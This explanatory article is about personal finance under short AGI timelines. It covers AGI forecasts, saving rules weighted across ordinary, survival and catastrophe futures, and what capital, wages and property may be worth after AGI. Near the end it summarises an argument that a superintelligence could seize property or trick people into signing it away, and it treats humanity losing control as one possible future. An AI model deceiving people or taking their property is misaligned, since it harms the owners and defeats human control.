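# How people expecting short AGI timelines save, borrow and invest

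## Why an AGI forecast bears on personal finances

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. People with "short timelines" believe that AGI is likely within about ten years. A broader term, transformative AI, covers any AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines the benign version as AI that raises growth in world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate.

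Households often make financial commitments that last decades. A 35-year-old who pays into a pension expects to retire in about thirty years, in a world where wages, prices and property work much as they do now. Student borrowers count on the salary their degree will bring, and people with mortgages count on a couple of decades of paychecks. Someone with short timelines expects AGI to arrive before the pension pays out or the loans are repaid, and so has to ask whether these commitments still make sense.

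### How soon forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of AGI published in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give one of the early forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On 10 November they predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean that an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a capability close to AGI, would exist before 2028.

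Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. He gives about a 20% chance that self-reinforcing AI research will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The broadest of the three samples is also the oldest. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked about an AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert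 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Combining these answers gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and an even chance by some date between 2050 and 2065, though this is rough because the figures are medians of separate answers.

The panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organization METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that those of superforecasters and AI experts, as well as Todd's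 own, had been too slow. But it is hard to infer from a few months of faster progress on software tasks how much sooner AI could do every desk job.

Forecasts can also change many times over the term of a mortgage. Less than three months before the November update, its most bullish author had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Patel's forecast made a similar jump. Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, though earlier that year the podcaster had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A household that rebuilt its finances around each new median would have to do so every few months.

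The possibility of AGI soon can matter for people's finances even if they don't think it likely. Erdil's median of 2040 isn't a short timeline on the definition above, but a one-in-five chance of upheaval before 2029 is far larger than most of the risks people buy insurance against.

### Three futures and the value of a dollar

The best use of a paycheck depends heavily on what happens after AGI arrives, as well as on when it arrives. The possibilities fall into three futures. In the ordinary future, no transformative AI arrives before the person retires. In the survival future, it arrives, and people stay alive and keep their property. In the catastrophe future, humanity goes extinct or loses all control.

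Informed people give weight to all three possibilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will resemble that of electricity, and another 35% that it will be on the scale of agriculture or greater. Whether a transformation would go well is just as uncertain. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Of the institute's experts, 57.5% expect AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

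Whether a given future favors saving more or less depends partly on the marginal value of money, which is how much good one more dollar would do its owner in that future. An extra $100 buys a week's food for someone living on $15,000 a year, but someone living on $500,000 would hardly notice it. Economists often simplify by assuming that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending, so a person who spends ten times as much gets a tenth as much good from the next dollar.

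Consumption smoothing means moving spending between years, by saving or borrowing, so that a dollar does about equal good in each. Suppose a worker will earn $60,000 a year for 40 years and then nothing for 20. Spending every paycheck would leave the worker with nothing to live on for the last 20 years. Saving $20,000 a year would let the worker spend $40,000 in each of the 60 years, ignoring interest.

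If a 50-year-old who spends $50,000 a year invests an extra $1,000 at 3% above inflation, it will be worth $1,558 in today's prices at age 65. The table applies the simplification above to four versions of that person's life at 65. The spending figures are invented for illustration. Using the same 3% return in every version where the account survives is a large assumption.

| Future | Yearly spending at 65 | Good done by a dollar, relative to today | The saved $1,000 does as much good as |
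|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on a reduced retirement income | $40,000 | 1.25 times | $1,947 today |
| Survival, with the new riches widely shared | $500,000 | 0.1 times | $156 today |
| Survival, with wages gone | $20,000 | 2.5 times | $3,895 today |
| Catastrophe | none | zero | nothing |

Spending the $1,000 now does $1,000 worth of good, so the 50-year-old should save it in the first and third rows and spend it in the second and fourth. Survival can favor either saving or spending, which causes much of the disagreement about saving.

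The case for saving less looks only at shared riches and catastrophe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish state it with a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation. ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive to see it. σ is how strongly they prefer steady spending over time, and g is the growth rate of consumption. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, 2% growth implies an interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth would imply a rate of 31% if everyone were certain of it. People who expect to be much richer or to die soon want to spend more now, so it would take a high interest rate to persuade them to save.

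A single household can't move the market rate, so for a household the rule instead gives the spending growth it would choose at that rate, which is (r − ρ)/σ a year. At a rate of 3%, and with the same preferences, a person wants spending to grow by 2% a year. If their income is about to grow by 30% a year, they can only achieve this by borrowing against future income and spending more now. If they instead come to believe in a 10% yearly risk of extinction, ρ rises to about 11% and they want spending to fall by about 8% a year, which also means spending heavily at the start.

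All this assumes that a household's spending grows when the economy does. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that economic growth "is not really one thing", and for a household the distinction that matters is between total growth and its own share. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents to a Federal Reserve Board economist's specification, models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it. Since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, the household's spending falls by a quarter. These values were chosen for the model and nobody has measured them, but the example shows that the third row of the table needs no exotic assumptions.

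Chow and colleagues grant that if only a small elite expects to get rich, everyone else may well go on saving. They reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on interest rates, and that growth of 30% a year could not happen without benefits across the whole economy. The first reply may be right about bond markets, but it does not help someone outside the elite. The second is a prediction about who will share in the gains, which a household cannot check before deciding how much to save.

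### Wages as wealth, and borrowing to invest

Most working people's largest asset is their human capital, which is the present value of the wages they can still expect to earn, with distant wages counted for less than near ones. Thirty more years at $50,000, discounted at 3% a year, are worth about $980,000. If AGI ends those wages after eight years, the figure drops to about $351,000. Someone with $100,000 in the bank would then have lost more than half of their total wealth, even though their bank balance hadn't changed. This is why a forecast about AI can matter so much to people who own no shares, and why AGI can frighten even those who think everybody will survive it.

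Leverage means holding assets worth more than one's own money by borrowing the rest. An investor with $10,000 might borrow another $10,000 and buy $20,000 of shares. If the shares rise by 30%, the investor repays the loan and keeps $16,000, a gain of 60%. A fall of 30% leaves $4,000, and a fall of 50% leaves nothing, even if the shares recover the following year. Investors who turn out to be right about AI can still suffer such losses. Dina (2026) reported in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* that the hedge fund Situational Awareness, whose founder predicts superintelligence in 2028, lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 after bets on AI stocks made with borrowed money went wrong.

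### One forecast, five recommendations

People have drawn at least five pieces of financial advice from the belief that AGI is close: save nothing, save more, borrow heavily, buy AI shares, and bet on a crash. They can't all be good advice for the same person, but each makes sense under some view of the three futures. Saving nothing, implied by Elon Musk's remark that people need not put money aside for retirement, makes sense if the future holds either catastrophe or an abundance that reaches everyone, but goes badly in an ordinary future or one where wages vanish. Saving more fits a future in which people survive and their existing wealth determines what they get; in a model by the economist Maresca (2025), households accept lower returns on their savings to gain that strategic advantage. Heavy borrowing works if the borrower ends up too rich to mind the debt or doesn't live to repay it,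 but in the ordinary future the borrower must repay it from an ordinary salary. Buying AI shares as a hedge, the strategy in Chen's model, requires that people survive, that property rights hold, and that publicly traded companies gain much of what workers lose; the likelier extinction is, the less the hedge is worth. A bet on a crash, which the economist Tyler Cowen has challenged believers in doom to make, succeeds only if prices fall while markets still pay out and the bettor still has time to enjoy the winnings. Two people who agree on the year AGI will arrive can therefore disagree on all five pieces of advice because they expect different consequences.

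The link between AGI forecasts and personal finances matters to people making their own financial decisions and to observers who want to know whether someone who predicts AGI by 2030 means it. A person deciding whether to pay into a pension or take out a loan can weigh the forecast alongside their age, debts and dependents. They can put odds on each future and ask which mistake would be hardest to recover from. An observer sees the choices but has to guess the odds behind them. Of two people who both expect AGI in 2030, one might stop paying into a pension because they fear extinction, while the other doubles their contributions because they fear a world without wages. People also stop contributing for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as needing the money to replace a roof.

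## Weighing the futures in which savings still matter

We can use a model with two periods, now and later, to calculate a saving rate from the probability of each of the three futures and the value of money in each.

### A saving rule for two periods

Suppose a person earns an income Y now, saves s of it, and will have only those savings to live on later. Leave out interest for the moment, so that they spend Y − s now and s later. Let u(c) be the good that spending c does them. The savings may turn out to be useless, so the later period gets a weight, q, and the person picks the s that makes this sum as large as possible:

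u(Y − s) + q·u(s)

We calculate q by multiplying the probability of each future by how useful savings would be there, compared with the ordinary future, and adding up the results. Catastrophe contributes zero. Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, weight each later period by the chance of living to see it, and Drouhin (2001), in *Lifetime Uncertainty and Time Preference*, starts from a two-period model of the same kind. Here q covers more than death, because savings can also lose their usefulness while their owner is alive.

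At the best s, the good lost by giving up one more dollar today equals q times the good that dollar would do later. Under log utility, where u is the logarithm of spending (the simplification behind the earlier table of lives at 65), this condition is 1/(Y − s) = q/s, which rearranges to:

s/Y = q/(1 + q)

When q is 1, this person saves half their income, because the two periods are equally long and nothing else will pay for the second. That 50% is a baseline for measuring how much less they save when q is below 1, not a recommended savings rate.

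Many people dislike uneven spending more than log utility implies. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, g, which is the σ of the Ramsey rule under another name, allows for this: the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to spending raised to the power g. If spending doubles, the next dollar does half as much good when g is 1 (which is log utility) and an eighth as much when g is 3. The rule becomes:

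s/(Y − s) = q^(1/g)

The exponent is 1/g because, with these preferences, a person's willingness to shift spending between years is the inverse of their risk aversion. Queen's University's *Lecture II* (2015) derives this relationship.

Someone who assigns a 40% probability to the ordinary future, 40% to survival and 20% to catastrophe has a q of 0.4 if savings matter only in the ordinary future. With log utility, they save 0.4/1.4 of their income, or 28.6%, which is 57% of the normal amount. With g = 3, they save 42.4%, or 85% of the normal amount. If savings matter just as much in the survival future, q is 0.8, and even with log utility they save 89% of the normal amount.

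| Odds of ordinary / survival / catastrophe | Usefulness of savings in the survival future | q | Share of normal saving, log utility | Share of normal saving, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 40 / 20 | None | 0.4 | 57% | 85% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | Same as in the ordinary future | 0.8 | 89% | 96% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 2.5 times the ordinary future | 1.4 | 117% | 106% |
| 20 / 53 / 27 | None | 0.2 | 33% | 74% |
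| 20 / 53 / 27 | Same as in the ordinary future | 0.73 | 85% | 95% |

The bottom two rows halve the chance that the person retires before AGI arrives. If savings stay useful afterward, this lowers saving only from 89% to 85% of normal under log utility. With the odds held at 40/40/20, switching from the belief that savings become useless to the belief that they stay useful raises saving from 57% to 89%. So the value of money after AGI, which depends on what happens to wages, prices and property, can matter more than the date. The date matters a lot mainly to people who think money will be useless once AGI exists. If a saved dollar would do 1.5 times as much good in the survival future as in the ordinary one, q is exactly 1, and the person should save the normal amount despite a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

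### How far to trust the percentages

The g = 3 column understates how sensitive saving is to changes in the forecast, because g also affects how useful savings are after AGI. If shared abundance raises a person's spending tenfold, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good under log utility but a thousandth as much with g = 3, so the survival future then adds almost nothing to q. If AGI instead halves their spending, the extra dollar does twice as much good under log utility and eight times as much with g = 3. The economist Charles Jones found that g was also decisive in how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for AI-driven growth. His models could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction with log utility, but only a much smaller chance with a g of 2 or more.

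High investment returns don't necessarily strengthen the case for saving either. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* gives the example of $1,000 growing to $1,000,000 by 2040, when there will be better things to buy, and concludes that saving it is probably the better choice. But according to the solutions to *Problem Set 2*, an economics exercise, when savings are the only later income, a higher return has no effect on saving under log utility and reduces it when g is above 1. Under log utility, each saved dollar buys a thousand times as much, but the saver is so much richer that each extra purchase does a thousandth as much good. The argument for saving therefore depends on there being better things to buy. If these included a treatment that added decades of healthy life, even the millionth dollar could be worth a great deal.

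The percentages also depend on the two periods being equally long. The worker in the earlier example, who earns $60,000 for 40 years and nothing for 20, normally saves $20,000 a year. With a weight of 0.4 on the whole retirement, the worker saves $10,000 under log utility, which is 50% of normal rather than 57%. With g = 3, the worker saves about $16,200, or 81%. As retirement gets shorter relative to working life, the percentage under log utility approaches q itself, which is roughly the proportional rule some people use for pensions.

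People cut their saving more deeply when they expect other income in old age. In the example with two equal periods, a public pension worth a fifth of current income lowers normal saving from 50% to 40% of income. With q at 0.4, the person with log utility saves 14% of income, or 36% of the normal amount, because the pension already covers the most valuable spending and savings would pay for comforts.

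Annuities can't compensate savers for the risk of human extinction, so the discount for that risk remains. Barro and Friedman show that uncertainty about one's own lifespan need not reduce saving if people can buy fairly priced annuities. Suppose 1,000 people each put $1,000 into a pool and only 400 live to collect. Each survivor receives $2,500, and this bonus exactly offsets the risk of dying first. Human extinction would leave nobody to collect, and if it doesn't happen, nobody has forfeited a share for the others to divide.

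### Acting as if the world survives

Some people who expect AGI soon save as though it weren't coming. They reason that their savings will be useless in a catastrophe whatever they do, so they should plan for the futures in which saving makes a difference, "acting as if the world survives". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues that traders can't profit from foreseeing extinction, since nobody would be around to get paid.

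The reasoning is exact when someone compares two ways of holding the same savings. If a person with the 40/40/20 odds has $10,000 to put into one of two funds, and both would be worth nothing to them in a catastrophe, they can ignore that future and choose as if the ordinary and survival futures each had a 50% chance. Raising the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 90% wouldn't change which fund is better, provided the other two futures stayed equally likely. The owner must also be able to spend either fund on the same dates. The reasoning therefore doesn't apply to a choice between an account locked until age 60 and one that could be spent next year, because the owner could use the second before any catastrophe.

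Ignoring catastrophe misleads people who are choosing between saving and spending now, because they enjoy what they buy today in every future, including one that ends badly ten years later. It leaves out a fifth of the benefit of spending but none of the benefit of saving. In the example where savings are equally useful in both other futures, it raises q from 0.8 to 1, so the person saves the full normal amount instead of the correct 89% of it under log utility or 96% with g = 3.

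That error is small, but it grows with the chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts catastrophe at 80% and expects savings to be fully useful otherwise should save 33% of the normal amount under log utility, or 74% with g = 3. If they acted as if the world were sure to survive, they would save 100%. People who also ignore the survival future, because they would be rich in it anyway, make the same mistake at lower odds of catastrophe. With 40/40/20 odds, they save as if the ordinary future were certain, but under log utility they should save 57% of the normal amount.

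### Poverty in old age and experiences forgone

Another argument for saving at a normal rate is that people are likely to regret saving too little more than saving too much. Someone who saves needlessly gives up some pleasures, and if they die in a catastrophe, they won't live to regret having saved. But someone who wrongly counts on AGI may reach 75 with no money and no way to earn any, and live with that mistake for years.

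A worker who saves $20,000 a year for eight years and then dies in a catastrophe has given up $160,000 worth of travel, time off and help to relatives, and has got nothing in return. That is a loss even if the worker doesn't live to regret it. If a loss counted only when someone regretted it, a person with a terminal illness would have no reason to take a last holiday.

The formula already accounts for the fact that losing a dollar does more harm in poverty than in comfort. As s approaches zero, the value of the first saved dollar rises without limit, so some saving is always optimal while q is above zero and there is no other income. Adding a separate penalty for regret would count the same harm twice, unless the feeling of having caused one's own poverty is a further harm. The $60,000 worker who halves their saving under log utility would retire on $20,000 a year instead of $40,000. Anyone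 who finds that intolerable probably has a g above 1. At g = 3, the worker would retire on about $32,300.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more practical case for saving "most (but not all)" of the usual amount. Mowshowitz thinks extra spending brings quickly diminishing returns. Living as if there were no tomorrow may be fun for a month, but over years it feels empty, and the looming bill causes dread. If so, saving less has smaller present benefits than the formula assumes. This is one writer's judgment about what makes people happy, and Mowshowitz allows that people differ.

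Mowshowitz also suggests doing the most important things on a bucket list early, which can be much cheaper than saving less in general. A person who takes a $5,000 trip at 45 instead of 65 loses 20 years of returns on the money, about $4,000 at 3% a year, but doesn't have to pay for the trip again at 65. They will have had the trip even if catastrophe comes before then. Similarly, one contributor to the online discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* described still saving for retirement, but spending more freely on quality of life and throwing more parties.

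The regret argument is stronger where mistakes are hard to reverse. Someone who saves too much can spend the money later, but someone who saves too little may be unable to earn it back, particularly if AGI has lowered their wages. That favors saving more now and waiting for better evidence. But waiting only helps if the evidence comes in time, since a catastrophe without warning would leave no chance to spend the extra savings.

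### Planning for a range of dates

So far q has been a single number, but AGI could arrive in any year before or after someone retires. Economists handle this by giving each future year its own weight. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that plan over an unlimited number of years and can foresee everything except when transformative AI will arrive. For a simpler example, suppose there is a 5% chance each year that savings become useless for good. Spending 10 years from now then has a weight of 0.60, and spending 30 years from now has a weight of 0.21. At zero interest, a person with log utility plans to spend 21% as much in year 30 as today, and a person with g = 3 plans to spend 60% as much.

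People often treat the median of a forecast as a known date. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that reducing one's uncertainty to a single number is "very bad for your own planning". Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading figure among people with short timelines. As of March 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. Kokotajlo considered 2028 the single most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050.

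Suppose someone accepts this forecast, plans to retire in January 2037, and thinks savings will be worthless once AGI exists. If they treat 2030 as certain, q is zero and they save nothing. But Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast leaves a 24% chance of no such AI by the end of the presidential term that finishes that month. With q at 0.24, they should save 39% of the normal amount under log utility and 77% with g = 3. So even a short-timelines forecast, combined with the assumption that AGI makes savings worthless, doesn't justify saving nothing for retirement.

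Treating a median forecast as certain can also lead people to take AGI too lightly. A person who retires in January 2029 and treats the 2030 median as certain would give no weight to AGI arriving first, though Kokotajlo put that chance at 28%. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ord could not rule out its arrival within nine months. The same error also makes plans unstable. Someone retiring in 2037 would go from saving nothing to saving normally if the median moved from 2036 to 2038, even if the underlying odds had changed by only a few percentage points.

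A saver chooses only this year's saving and can revise the plan next year. The weight, q, rises with each year that AGI doesn't arrive, even if nobody learns anything else. On Kokotajlo's March 2026 odds, q starts at 0.24 for the person retiring in 2037. It rises to 0.33 if AGI hasn't arrived by January 2029, and to 0.65 if it hasn't arrived by January 2033. Reapplying the two-period log rule at each date raises saving from 39% of normal to 50% and then 79%. By 2033, though, only four years of paychecks remain, which is a good reason to save something before then.

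Saving too little costs a younger worker little if they correct it soon. Suppose the $60,000 worker saves $10,000 a year instead of $20,000 for the first five years of their career, then becomes convinced that the ordinary future is coming. If they spread their remaining money evenly, they can spend about $39,100 a year for life instead of $40,000. If they instead save nothing for the first 20 years, they can spend only $30,000 a year from then on, half of what they spent before. Interest would make both delays more expensive.

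Kokotajlo's own forecasts show how much timelines may change. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median date for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018. It moved to 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by December 2022, then back to December 2030 by January 2026. Someone who stopped saving in December 2022 because of the 2027 median would by then have missed three years of contributions, with nearly five more years until the new median date. Within three months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would value above its entire human software staff from late 2029 to mid-2028.

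Savers who take their dates from headlines can also confuse different kinds of forecast. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the year it once considered most likely with its newer median dates, which exaggerated its change of mind. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that since August 2026 the group's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A household that uses those dates has to add its own estimate of the chance that governments or companies slow AI down. Any such chance gives more weight to later years, when the household might still need a pension.

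## What money may be worth after AGI

The saving formula needs an estimate of how useful savings would be to someone who lives through the arrival of AGI. Nobody has observed an economy after AGI, so every estimate rests on theory and historical analogy.

### Wages and the price of machines

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), L Rudolf L argues that AI makes capital a general substitute for labor. Capital here means things like factories, data centers and software, and the money to pay for them. Suppose an accountant earns $80,000 a year and an AI can do the same work for $8,000. Employers then have little reason to pay any accountant more than $8,000, while the owner of the data center that runs the AI keeps earning. If this happens in nearly every occupation, people's incomes will depend on what they own.

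Rudolf also expects money to buy results more easily after AGI. Today even very rich people struggle to hire exceptional talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX has far outperformed it. After AGI, anyone with enough computing power could run many copies of an exceptional AI, so rich people could achieve more with their money than they can now, while talented people who aren't rich would achieve less.

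This is mainly an argument about power. Rudolf thinks governments could use AI wealth to pay everyone a comfortable basic income, and sketches how private charity might do it instead. In Rudolf's example, after American billionaires' wealth has doubled 16 times, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. Someone who hopes to fund a political cause may therefore have good reason to save for this future, while a person who only wants a secure old age needs savings if the basic income doesn't come.

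In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel explain why owners of capital might receive almost all income. In the past, capital and labor have needed each other. Extra hammers are of little use without people to swing them, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can swing the hammers, additional capital stays useful, and the owners' share of income can approach 100%.

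The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how readily firms replace labor with capital when their relative price changes. In a standard model, the ratio of capital income to wages varies with capital per worker raised to the power (e − 1)/e. Suppose capital owners start with 36% of all income, and capital then quadruples while the number of workers stays the same. The owners' share falls to 12% if e is 0.5 and rises to 53% if e is 2. Even in the second case, total wages rise by about 36%, because the extra capital makes workers more productive.

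So workers can receive a shrinking share of income and still earn more. Trammell and Patel accept that wages might be very high in a fully automated economy. Wages would fall to what machines cost only if machines replaced workers outright, as in the accountant's case.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the owners of capital will end up with everything. Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that this would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital to stay profitable enough to keep accumulating forever. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better hardware comes out, and savers want a 3% return, new hardware has to earn 33% a year to be worth buying. Albrecht thinks the owners' share could instead settle at 60% or 70%.

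That is a good objection to the extreme forecast, but it is little reassurance to the accountant, because wages in one occupation can collapse even if workers as a whole still get 30% of national income. Obsolescence also hurts savers, who may own data centers that are already outdated.

An ordinary household's capital may also do better or worse than capital in general. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public shares held by households, and the bottom half owned 1%. Poorer households' wealth is more often in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Many fast-growing AI companies are also private, which keeps most small investors out. A saver can therefore agree that capital will matter more and still doubt that a house and a small pension will gain much.

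### A race to own AI labor

Maresca's model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* gives households a more specific reason to save. Before transformative AI, all households have the same wealth and earn the same wages. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. The total amount of labor stays fixed, but the income from it now goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on its wealth at that moment:

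share of AI labor = (household's wealth)^λ ÷ (sum of every household's wealth^λ)

If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household with twice the wealth gets twice the share, and at higher values it gets more than twice the share. The shares then never change.

For example, suppose 100 households each own $100,000 and earn $50,000 a year, and one of them saves an extra $10,000 before AI arrives. With λ at 1, and ignoring growth, that household will receive about $4,900 a year more than it used to earn in wages, on top of the normal return on its savings. That is almost 50% a year on the extra money, so every household wants to do the same. If they all save an extra $10,000, each gets only the $50,000 it would have had anyway. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma.

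To estimate the size of the effect, Maresca uses log utility, a 1% yearly discount on the future, and two sets of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. One roughly follows the forecasts of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the other those of the forecasting website Metaculus, which put more probability on the next few years. The model gives these interest rates for the first year:

| How wealth affects shares of AI labor | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
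|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| In proportion (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| Strongly favors the rich (λ = 4) | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Competition for AI labor pushes up the one-year rate, because owning capital counts toward a household's share of that labor and lending money doesn't. Expecting faster growth hardly changes the rate. At 3%, every household would want to borrow to buy capital and none would want to lend, so the rate has to rise until households no longer want to borrow. Households save about 80% of output at first, and the return on capital falls because there is so much of it. Since the households are identical, none actually borrows or lends. The 16% is the rate at which none wants to, so it isn't a forecast of what savings accounts will pay.

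Nobody has measured λ, and the case for extra saving depends on it. With λ at 0, households save less than they otherwise would, and for the first 5 to 12 years they consume more than the economy produces. Maresca assumes that wealth brings control over AI labor, through markets or politics, without modeling how. Maresca also assumes that the supply of AI labor is fixed. If companies could keep building AI workers, people who missed the initial allocation could buy some later, and there would be less to gain from being rich when it happened. Maresca describes the 80% saving rate as extreme and expects real households to react less.

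Even if households do compete for shares of AI labor by saving, small savers might have no chance of getting much. When λ is 1, someone with a tenth of the typical household's wealth gets a tenth of the typical share. When λ is 4, they get one ten-thousandth of it, and doubling their savings raises that to only 16 ten-thousandths. So a poor household that believes wealth will decide everything after AGI can have a reason not to save for a share of AI labor.

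### If the basics become nearly free

If AI makes food, medicine and most services very cheap, even poor people could live well and extra money would add little. Scott Alexander raises this possibility in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Rudolf on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The only advantage of being rich might then be the ability to buy prestige goods, such as land on Earth or objects made before AGI.

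Housing could keep the cost of living high even if most other prices fall. Suppose a person spends $16,000 a year on housing and $24,000 on everything else. If the price of everything else falls by 90%, the same life costs $18,400. If rents also double, it costs $34,400, and someone without wages would still have to worry about money. It isn't clear whether rents would rise or fall. Alexander expects land on Earth to become far more valuable if the human population keeps growing, but Trammell and Patel think that living near other people will matter less to the economy, and that natural resources may take only a small share of income for a long time. They point out that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

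Jobs may disappear before living costs fall, because an employer can replace a worker as soon as AI is cheaper, while housing won't become cheap until robots build it and officials allow it. A person who loses their job three years before the basics become nearly free has to pay for those three years at roughly today's prices. Savings could be extremely useful during that gap even if nobody needs them afterward.

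### Public income and taxes on capital

Governments could also make private savings less important by paying people an income. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a good outcome, includes a citizen's dividend of $1 million per American by 2035, according to Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* But the scenario is explicitly a recommendation, not a prediction, so savers can't take it as a forecast that they will receive the dividend.

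Trammell and Patel think that redistribution should get easier in one respect, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They want a steeply progressive global tax on capital. Capital is hard to tax because owners can move their investments abroad. An investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes needs close to a decade to double the amount there at a 5% return, but only a year at a 100% return. Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax would lead people to save and build less, which would lower wages for as long as workers are still needed.

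Rudolf is more pessimistic about politics. Large falls in inequality have come from war, revolution, state collapse or plague, and governments that don't need people's work will have less reason to look after them. But a country can be extremely unequal and still pay everyone enough to live on. Rudolf's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil and a great standard of living for everyone. Most people there could manage without savings from before AGI. Residents of countries with no AI industry to tax have more reason to worry, since Rudolf doubts that rich countries would pay a basic income to foreigners.

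A generous basic income could also make it easy to catch up with people who saved earlier. Alexander imagines that investments grow 1,000-fold in a year and everyone gets $50,000 from the government. Someone who invested half of that would have $25 million a year later. With these hypothetical numbers, $25,000 saved before AGI would be worth no more than half of one year's payments.

Private savings would still protect people if a government cut its payments to them. Some kinds of public support offer part of the same protection. Universal basic capital gives citizens shares in companies instead of just cash, and a sovereign wealth fund owns shares on the public's behalf. Epoch AI's *Controlling the Capital After AGI* concludes that either gives people more control than a basic income. People need less in private savings when their public income is more secure.

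### Keeping what one owns

All of this assumes that people keep their property. Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) that they won't. Property rights depend on someone being able to enforce them, and a superintelligence would be more powerful than any government or court. The Aztecs' wealth didn't protect them from the Spanish. Even an AI that respected contracts could trick people into signing their property away, and one that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over.

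In a comment on the essay, Alexander defends the more ordinary possibility that money keeps its value. AI companies currently train their models to follow written specifications, which tell the models to help users and respect the law. If that approach works, politicians and business owners will still be in charge after AGI, and they will be rich and want money to stay valuable. Guive Assadi argues, in the host's summary on AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that property rights are a stable way to coordinate. AIs that owned property would also have something to lose if taking it became normal. Lermen replies that AIs could respect one another's property but not humans'.

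A saver should avoid counting the same danger twice. If humans lose all control and AIs seize everything, that is the catastrophe future, in which savings are already assumed to be worthless, so the odds of the survival future shouldn't include it. The survival future still carries the risk that people stay in control but some lose their property to others.

Small owners seem the most exposed to losing their property. *How Much of Their Original Capital Did the French Nobility Retain* describes an imaginary group of nobles who make the law and the kingdom's finances so complicated that they can dispossess the other nobles legally, without violence. Something similar could happen to people with a few thousand dollars in a fund they don't understand. But even if they lost most of their savings, the rest could be very valuable to people with no wages.

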